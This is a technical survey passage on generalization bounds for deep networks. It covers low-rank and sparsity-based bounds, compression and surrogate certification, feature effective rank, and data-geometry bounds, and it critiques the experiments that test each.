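
### Why weight decay favours low rank

Is there any reason to expect trained layers to have low rank? The clearest argument concerns linear networks, which have no activations and therefore compute a single matrix A = W_L ⋯ W₁. Ledent and colleagues quote a 2021 theorem by Dai, Karzand and Srebro on the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given A. If the hidden layers are wide enough, that minimum is

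L · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …),

where the σ_j are the singular values of A. Weight decay on the separate layers therefore acts like a penalty on the Schatten quasi-norm of A with p = 2/L.

The formula is easy to check for a single direction. To stretch that direction by σ in total, the layers need factors that multiply to σ. The sum of the squared factors is smallest when each factor equals σ^(1/L), which gives L · σ^(2/L). With many layers, σ^(2/L) is close to 1 for any moderate σ, so a weak direction adds almost as much to the weight decay penalty as a strong one. Weight decay therefore favours a few strong directions over many weak ones.

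Compare a matrix that has one singular value of 1 with a matrix that has ten of 0.316. Their Frobenius norms are equal.

| Depth L | Cost with one singular value | Cost with ten singular values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 79 | 7.9 |

As L grows, the ratio approaches 10, the ratio of the ranks.

For these linear networks, Ledent and colleagues prove a bound whose main term has no separate factor that grows with depth. In the limit of many layers, the bound requires on the order of (K + D) · rank(A) examples for K classes and D input coordinates. With 10 classes, the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and a rank of 5, this is about 4,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

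The evidence from activations is less direct, because the bound requires low-rank weights. Ledent and colleagues cite work by Arthur Jacot and others showing that, under specific conditions, the ranks of the hidden layers' outputs tend towards a common "bottleneck rank", the smallest dimension that can represent the data. Low-rank activations are related to low-rank weights: if the inputs to a layer lie in an r-dimensional subspace, some matrix of rank at most r gives the same outputs on them. Weight decay also tends to shrink the part of a matrix that acts only on unused directions, since that part does not affect the training loss. However, after finite training, a matrix may still have full rank even if its inputs do not. Ledent and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that a bound based on low-rank activations could be better.

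### Sparse weights

In 2026, Nong and Ledent applied the same splitting method to individual weights. They replace the singular values with the absolute values of the entries, so M^p now limits the sum of |W_jk|^p over all entries, with p at most 1. At most (M/τ)^p entries exceed the threshold τ, and parameter counting covers these. Specifying their positions adds only a logarithmic factor. The other entries, at most w² of them, have a combined squared Frobenius norm of at most w²τ², and a norm-based cover handles them. With the best threshold, the logarithm of the covering number for one layer is of order

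(w · MB/t)^(2p/(p+2)).

Here the width w is inside the power, so its influence disappears as p approaches 0, whereas the low-rank version has a factor of w outside the power.

In the deep version, S again enters the gap with exponent p/(p+2). The width factor in front of the quasi-norms is w^(3p/(2(p+2))), which for w = 1,000 and p = 0.5 is about 8, compared with 63 in the low-rank bound. The new bound is not always smaller, because the entries of a matrix can have a much larger quasi-norm than its singular values. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all 0.001 has rank one and spectral norm 1. With p = 0.5, the sum of p-th powers is 1 for its singular values but about 32,000 for its entries.

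As p approaches 0, the result becomes the bound of order √(L · N/n) used earlier for the binary tree, where N is the number of non-zero weights in the whole network. Nong and Ledent also prove this limiting bound directly, by applying parameter counting to every possible level of sparsity. If 1% of the weights in ten layers of width 1,000 are non-zero, then N is 100,000 and the bound requires about 10⁶ examples, the same as for ten dense layers of rank 10. Ordinary gradient descent rarely produces weights that are exactly zero, so the versions with p > 0, which also allow many small weights, are more relevant to trained networks.

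Nong and Ledent use two simple matrices to show that neither result is better in general. A diagonal matrix has few non-zero entries but can have full rank, while a rank-one matrix can have no zero entries. The counts for each matrix in the limits p → 0, for width 1,000 and ignoring constants, are as follows.

| Matrix | Low-rank bound | Weight-sparsity bound |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, no zeros on the diagonal | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
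| Rank one, no zero entries | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Neither bound captures the structure in the sum of two such matrices. About 3,000 numbers describe the sum, but it is dense and has rank at least 999, so the parameter count in each bound is about a million. Nong and Ledent suggest future work on a bound that combines the two kinds of structure, which would cover this case.

### Sparse activations

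A ReLU layer can also be sparse because many of its neurons output zero, even if all its weights are non-zero. Ramchandran Muthukumar and Jeremias Sulam used this in 2023 to improve the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. As Nong and Ledent describe it, the result replaces the factor √w with √k, where k is the largest number of active neurons in any layer on any training example. It also replaces each matrix's spectral norm with the largest spectral norm of any submatrix with at most k rows and k columns. If at most 40 of the 1,000 neurons in each layer are active, changing √w to √k alone makes the bound five times smaller and reduces the required number of examples by a factor of 25.

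The result requires the inactive neurons to stay inactive when the weights change slightly, so their inputs must be well below zero. The training loss in the bound penalizes examples where these inputs are not.

A layer of width 1,000 that only rearranges its inputs has a weight matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Ignoring depth, constants and logarithms, the 2017 spectral bounds and parameter counting both require about a million examples for this layer. The activation-sparsity bound requires 40,000 if 40 neurons are active, and the weight-sparsity bound requires 1,000. For a dense weight matrix with few active neurons, the activation-sparsity bound could be smaller than the weight-sparsity bound.

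### Experiments with rank and sparsity

Ledent and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST with networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of width 300 to 700. To encourage low rank, they placed four linear layers before each nonlinear one and used the strongest weight decay that still gave at least 90% accuracy. They then chose the largest margin that at most 10% of the training examples failed to reach.

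Accuracy and the generalization gap stayed roughly constant as the width increased. All the bounds grew, but the low-rank bounds grew more slowly than the others. The comparison included a low-rank bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio that contains an unspecified constant raised to the power L. Ledent and colleagues set this constant to 1 and to 2, which favored that bound, since they estimate that the constant is at least 11.

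The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, and varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000. Training constrained the spectral norms of the weight matrices to 1, which removes much of the problem that the exponent p/(p+2) is meant to solve. With p chosen separately for each layer, the best value was often 0 for the convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected ones. This makes sense because a convolutional filter already has few weights, and repeating it across the image increases the spectral norm of the full matrix.

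They also fixed p at the same value for all layers and compared each bound with its own value at width 100. For moderate p, the bounds grew linearly up to a width of about 300, as parameter counting did at all widths. The bounds then stayed roughly constant up to 700, as the test error did, before rising again less regularly. They trained only one network per width, so some of these changes could be random.

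Nong and Ledent trained a similar CIFAR-10 architecture, with fully connected layers of width 400 to 1,000, using a penalty on the entries' quasi-norm for p = 0.5. Both their bound and the low-rank bound were much smaller than the parameter-counting bound. Loss augmentation increased the best values of p. The same effect appears in the table for the low-rank bound, because a smaller product of norms makes a larger p worthwhile.

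These experiments show that the bounds respond to low rank and sparsity when training is designed to produce them. Nong and Ledent's penalty directly reduces the quantity in their bound, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

Neither paper plots complete bounds. Nong and Ledent truncate all logarithmic terms. Ledent and colleagues leave out constants and logarithmic factors, noting that this is common practice and that some of the competing bounds have no explicit constants. Omitting these factors is reasonable for comparing growth with width, but they are large. For one 1,000 × 1,000 layer with B, γ and the spectral norm equal to 1, and 50,000 examples, they multiply Nong and Ledent's complexity term by about 740. For the ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, the low-rank bound is about 4.5 without these factors and about 130,000 with the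 constants in Ledent and colleagues' general theorem.

Ledent and colleagues, like Nong and Ledent, acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks. Nong and Ledent add that all uniform convergence bounds without data-dependent priors share this limitation. Even without constants and logarithms, their bound in the sparse limit, √(L · N/n), is below 1 only if L · N is smaller than n. A ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would therefore need fewer than 5,000 non-zero weights.

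## Bounds from compression, learned features and data geometry

Bounds below 1 exist for networks with millions of weights. They don't use the product of norms, and they usually apply to a modified network. Other recent bounds apply to the original network and still use norms, but the norms appear inside a logarithm or are combined with the distances between data points.

### Noisy and compressed networks

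The norm-based PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues sets the noise by a worst-case formula. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy instead searched numerically for the noise that gives the smallest bound on the actual data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a standard form of the theorem behind such searches. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average error on new data ≤ average error on the sample + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

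where both averages are over the noisy networks. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a KL divergence of 5,000, the last term is 0.22. Depth and norms do not appear in the formula, although they influence how much noise the network tolerates.

The KL divergence can be much smaller if one trains a network on part of the data, centres the prior on the result, and computes the bound on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues did this for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, using 60% or 70% of the training set for the first stage. The KL divergence was only 1.62, and the bound on the noisy network's error was 14.0%, compared with a test error of 11.3%. But so small a divergence means the second stage hardly changed the network, so computing this bound is close to ordinary testing on held-out data.

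Compression bounds use the length of a code instead. If a code fixed in advance describes the trained network in ℓ bits, the finite-class argument limits the gap to

√((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With 50,000 images, this falls to 0.1 only if ℓ is at most about 1,400 bits. At full precision, the small Inception network from the random-label experiments takes about 37,000 times as many bits.

SubLoRA, a 2024 method by Lotfi and colleagues, achieves such short codes by restricting what training can change. It freezes the existing weights and adds a low-rank correction that must lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Only the correction's coordinates in that subspace need storing, and they are rounded and encoded. With a ResNet18 pretrained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, Bazinet and colleagues needed only about 0.03 kilobytes for the correction. The compressed network had a test error of 15.0%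 and a bound of 20.2%. However, searching for the smallest bound tended to select corrections so short that they barely improved on the pretrained network, if at all.

These methods give guarantees for the noisy or compressed network, not for the original trained network. They also don't explain why one architecture generalizes better than another, because a short code shows that a particular network is simple but not which architectures lead training to simple networks.

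The non-vacuous bounds for the largest models have the same limitation. Than and Phan report that Lotfi and colleagues obtained such bounds in 2024 for the GPT-2 and LLaMA2 language models after quantizing, fine-tuning and compressing them. They object that a bound for the modified model need not apply to the original. Than and Phan's own figures are for unmodified image networks with up to 600 million weights, and include a bound of 0.3 for a network with a validation error of 0.2. Because of the flaw in their proof, these figures are not guarantees.

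### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a simple network to the original one. Let f be the original network and h a surrogate with a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two must predict different labels. Therefore

error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the disagreement requires new inputs but no labels, and the theorem allows for the sampling error in this estimate. The theorem places no conditions on the architecture of f or how f was trained.

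The experiments certified a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 99% confidence. After removing a validation set, they set aside 20% of the training images to measure disagreement. Some surrogates were trained on only a subset of the labelled images, so that the rest could serve as a test set. The bound must include a penalty for the number of possible subsets if the choice of subset depends on the data, as with the Pick-To-Learn algorithm, but not if the subset is random.

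| Surrogate | Bound on the original network's error, MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Trained on a subset chosen by Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Noisy | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

On the same networks, the norm-based bound of Galanti and colleagues was about 3 million for MNIST and 4 × 10¹⁹ for CIFAR-10. Than and Phan's bound, which Bazinet and colleagues computed on the held-out images, was 86.6% for MNIST and 90.6% for CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of random guessing.

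The bound gets looser when the original network f is more accurate than its compressed surrogate h, because an image that h gets wrong and f gets right counts twice, as an error of h and as a disagreement between the two. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and the original network 5.8%, so they must disagree on at least 9.1% of images. The bound adds the surrogate's error to the disagreement rate, so with this surrogate it could not fall below about 24%, even with unlimited data.

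If the held-out images have labels, testing the original network directly is better. With the 9,000 images set aside for CIFAR-10, Hoeffding's inequality would bound that network's error by about 7.4%. The surrogate method is therefore most useful when labels are scarce but inputs are plentiful. The best surrogate in the table also gets its guarantee from an ordinary test, so the tightest certificate contains no measure of complexity and does not explain why the network generalizes.

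Bazinet and colleagues also certified two 2019 language models, GPT-2 and the smaller DistilBERT, which they used to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained compressed surrogates to imitate these models on the unlabelled reviews. The loss in this experiment was always below 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but a much higher bound, 0.152. GPT-2's surrogate was less accurate, with a test loss of 0.035 compared with 0.015 for DistilBERT's.

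Comparing two networks can be useful even when neither has a good bound. For both language models, at least one version with weights rounded to 4 bits had a disagreement bound of about 2%, so rounding lowered its accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

### Counting the directions that features use

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Shaojie Li and Yunbei Xu, returns to the internal structure of the original network. For a fully connected network, and without constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap is

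√( Σ (w_i + w_(i−1)) · r_i / n ).

The sum runs over the layers. Layer i has w_(i−1) inputs and w_i outputs, and r_i is the effective rank of its input features, the vectors that the previous layer outputs on the data. The bound of Ledent and colleagues depends instead on the rank of the weights.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its input features lie in only 20 directions, changing how the matrix acts on the other 980 doesn't affect the outputs, so only 20 numbers per output matter, or 20,000 in total. Describing the 20 directions takes roughly another 20,000. With 50,000 examples, √(40,000/50,000) is about 0.89, compared with √(1,000,000/50,000) ≈ 4.5 when all the weights are counted.

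The second 20,000 is necessary because the proof's prior must not depend on the data, so it can't be concentrated on the right directions in advance. Li and Xu spread the prior over all possible sets of directions, and prove that this adds a term to the bound similar in size to the one for describing the weights once the directions are known.

Their bound also assigns a separate complexity to each trained network. Suppose a share q of the prior lies on networks whose losses differ from the trained network's by at most about ε on average. The gap of the trained network is then at most of order

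ε + √(ln(1/q)/n),

plus a small term for the confidence level. If q is one in a million, ln(1/q) is 13.8. This resembles a PAC-Bayes bound with noise that covers only these similar networks. Since they all have nearly the same losses as the trained network, the guarantee applies to that network itself.

### Where the product of norms goes

To find out which networks are similar, Li and Xu change the layers one at a time. For two layers without activations, the change is exactly

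W₂′W₁′ − W₂W₁ = W₂′(W₁′ − W₁) + (W₂′ − W₂)W₁.

The last term applies the change in the second layer to the features from the trained first layer. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify each change by at most the product of their spectral norms. Here, that product affects only the logarithmic factor for each direction counted in the effective rank, and which directions are counted.

The product of norms has little influence only if the features are strongly compressed, meaning that their strength falls quickly from one direction to the next. The eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the features' coordinates measure this strength. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, multiplying them all by a million brings only six more directions above the threshold. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k², the same change multiplies the number of directions above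 the threshold by 1,000, up to the width of the layer.

Replacing ln(1 + x) with the larger quantity x in Li and Xu's bound gives a spectral-norm bound. For 20 layers of norm 1.5, keeping the logarithm reduces a factor of about 11 million to 16. Long and Sedghi's convolutional bound has the same advantage.

The explicit example of an exponential improvement is much simpler. It has one layer with a single weight of 1, every input equals B, and the sample size is B⁴. Ignoring constants and, for the spectral bound, logarithms, the new bound is √(ln B)/B² and the spectral bound is 1/B. For B = 100, these are 0.0002 and 0.01. The paper writes B as e^t, which makes the improvement exponential in t, but it is roughly proportional to B. The example involves neither depth nor feature compression, and a parameter-counting bound for one weight would give a similar improvement. It also compares two upper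 bounds that both shrink to zero, rather than the true gaps.

### Experiments with wider and deeper networks

Li and Xu trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers had width 2,048, and the width of the other seven ranged from 64 to 4,096. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNets with 20 to 110 layers. They call the sum in their bound, including its logarithmic factors, the Riemannian dimension. The last column shows the square root of the ratio of this dimension to the number of training examples (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10).

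| Network | Weights | Generalization gap | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 2.05 points | 64 million | 33 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 1.86 points | 53 million | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 2.10 points | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.52 points | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 6.95 points | 10.0 million | 14 |
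| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 5.76 points | 2.6 million | 7 |

The Riemannian dimension fell by a quarter as the MNIST networks widened, although the number of weights grew 19-fold. Over the same range, the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues rose from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The dimension fell because the features used a smaller share of the available directions. Features entering the final layer had an effective rank of 13 out of 64 in the narrowest network and 14 out of 4,096 in the widest. In the fourth layer, the effective rank was 61 out of 64 in the narrowest and 59 out of 4,096 in the widest.

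Every value in the last column is far above 1, so the bound is still vacuous, even before its remaining constants are included. For most of these networks, the Riemannian dimension also exceeds the number of weights, partly because it includes logarithmic factors. It also does not track the gap on MNIST, which shows no clear trend with width. In the ResNets, the dimension and the gap both fell overall as depth increased, but from 20 to 32 layers the dimension rose while the gap fell.

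The ResNet figures need more caution, because the theorem covers only fully connected networks and the calculation treats each ResNet as one. To save memory, Li and Xu estimated the ranks from random projections to at most an eighth of the original dimension. Every rank listed for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 equals this limit, so the true ranks could be higher. For ResNet-110, the effective rank at the input is listed as zero, which would mean that the first layer's weights barely affect the output at the chosen precision. That is hard to reconcile with a test error below 6%. The zero may arise because the calculation measures the later layers' amplification by the product of their spectral norms, which is unreliable for networks with shortcuts and batch normalization.

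The bound offers a reason why a wider network need not generalize worse, since a lower feature rank can offset the extra width. This comes closer to explaining an effect of architecture than a certificate does. But the ranks are measured after training, and the theorem does not predict that widening a network will lower them.

### What the training data cannot show

The theorem that holds without further conditions uses the features of both the training examples and the whole population, but the population's features are unknown. The training features alone are not enough because training can arrange them, as with the embeddings of Yu and colleagues, so their rank could be far lower than that of the features of new images.

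To compute the bound from the training set alone, Li and Xu add a two-part condition. In the directions that count towards the effective rank, the features of new data may be stronger than those of the training data by at most a constant factor. In all other directions, they must stay near or below the threshold for counting a direction. The condition must hold simultaneously for every layer, precision and network in the class. The paper does not prove that it holds for trained networks and presents this as an open problem. As an alternative, it suggests splitting the sample and measuring the features on examples not used in training.

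A second condition of the theorem limits the amplification by later layers, both in the trained network and in the nearby networks used in the proof. The experiments use the product of the trained network's spectral norms, which the paper notes does not guarantee this limit for the nearby networks.

### Distances between test and training points

Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, use the geometry of the data more directly. Labels are vectors, and the test error is the average squared distance between output and label. Take a test point x′ with label y′ and any training point x with label y. If the network fits the training data perfectly, then f(x) = y, and the triangle inequality gives

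|f(x′) − y′| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |y − y′|.

The first term on the right is at most K · |W₁(x′ − x)|, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the first, or 1 if that is larger. Choosing the best training point for each test point gives

test error ≤ K² · average of the smallest (|W₁(x′ − x)| + |y′ − y|)².

For example, if K = 1 and some training image with the same label is 0.3 away from a test image after the first weight matrix is applied, the squared error on the test image is at most 0.09. The inequality holds for any two sets of points, even if they come from different distributions. But evaluating it requires the test points and their labels, which are enough to measure the test error directly, so it does not predict test error from training data alone.

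For an ordinary network, one would bound K by the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The result becomes independent of the architecture only for networks that Bapu and colleagues construct by hand. In these networks, the first layer's weights solve W₁x = y for all training points, and every later layer passes the output on unchanged, so K = 1 at any depth. The widths must not increase from layer to layer. All these networks compute the same function, a linear map followed by a ReLU, with at most a constant shift. The bound is therefore the same for all of them and cannot explain why one architecture would generalize better than another.

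The construction requires linearly independent training inputs, so n cannot exceed the input dimension D. For CIFAR-10, this allows at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images. MNIST images have 784 pixels but span only about 550 dimensions, because many pixels are white in every image. The experiments therefore stopped at 550 examples, less than 1% of the training set.

Bapu and colleagues report that the bound exceeds the test error on MNIST by 22% on average, with the ratio of bound to test error ranging from 1.15 to 1.42. These figures come from the constructed networks, with one hidden layer, 20 to 200 training images and a fixed set of 20 test images.

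The close agreement follows almost entirely from the construction. Suppose each label has a 1 for the correct digit and 0 elsewhere. Since W₁x = y on the training set, a training image with the same label as the test image contributes |W₁x′ − y′|, and by the triangle inequality no other training image can contribute less. The bound is therefore the squared test error of the linear map before the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. The 22% measures how much the ReLU reduces that error.

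For networks trained from random initial weights, the bound was between 29 and 48 times the test error, averaging 34.5 times. It increased with depth, but less for small samples. Bapu and colleagues attribute the bound's poor performance to the product of spectral norms, which overestimates K for these networks.
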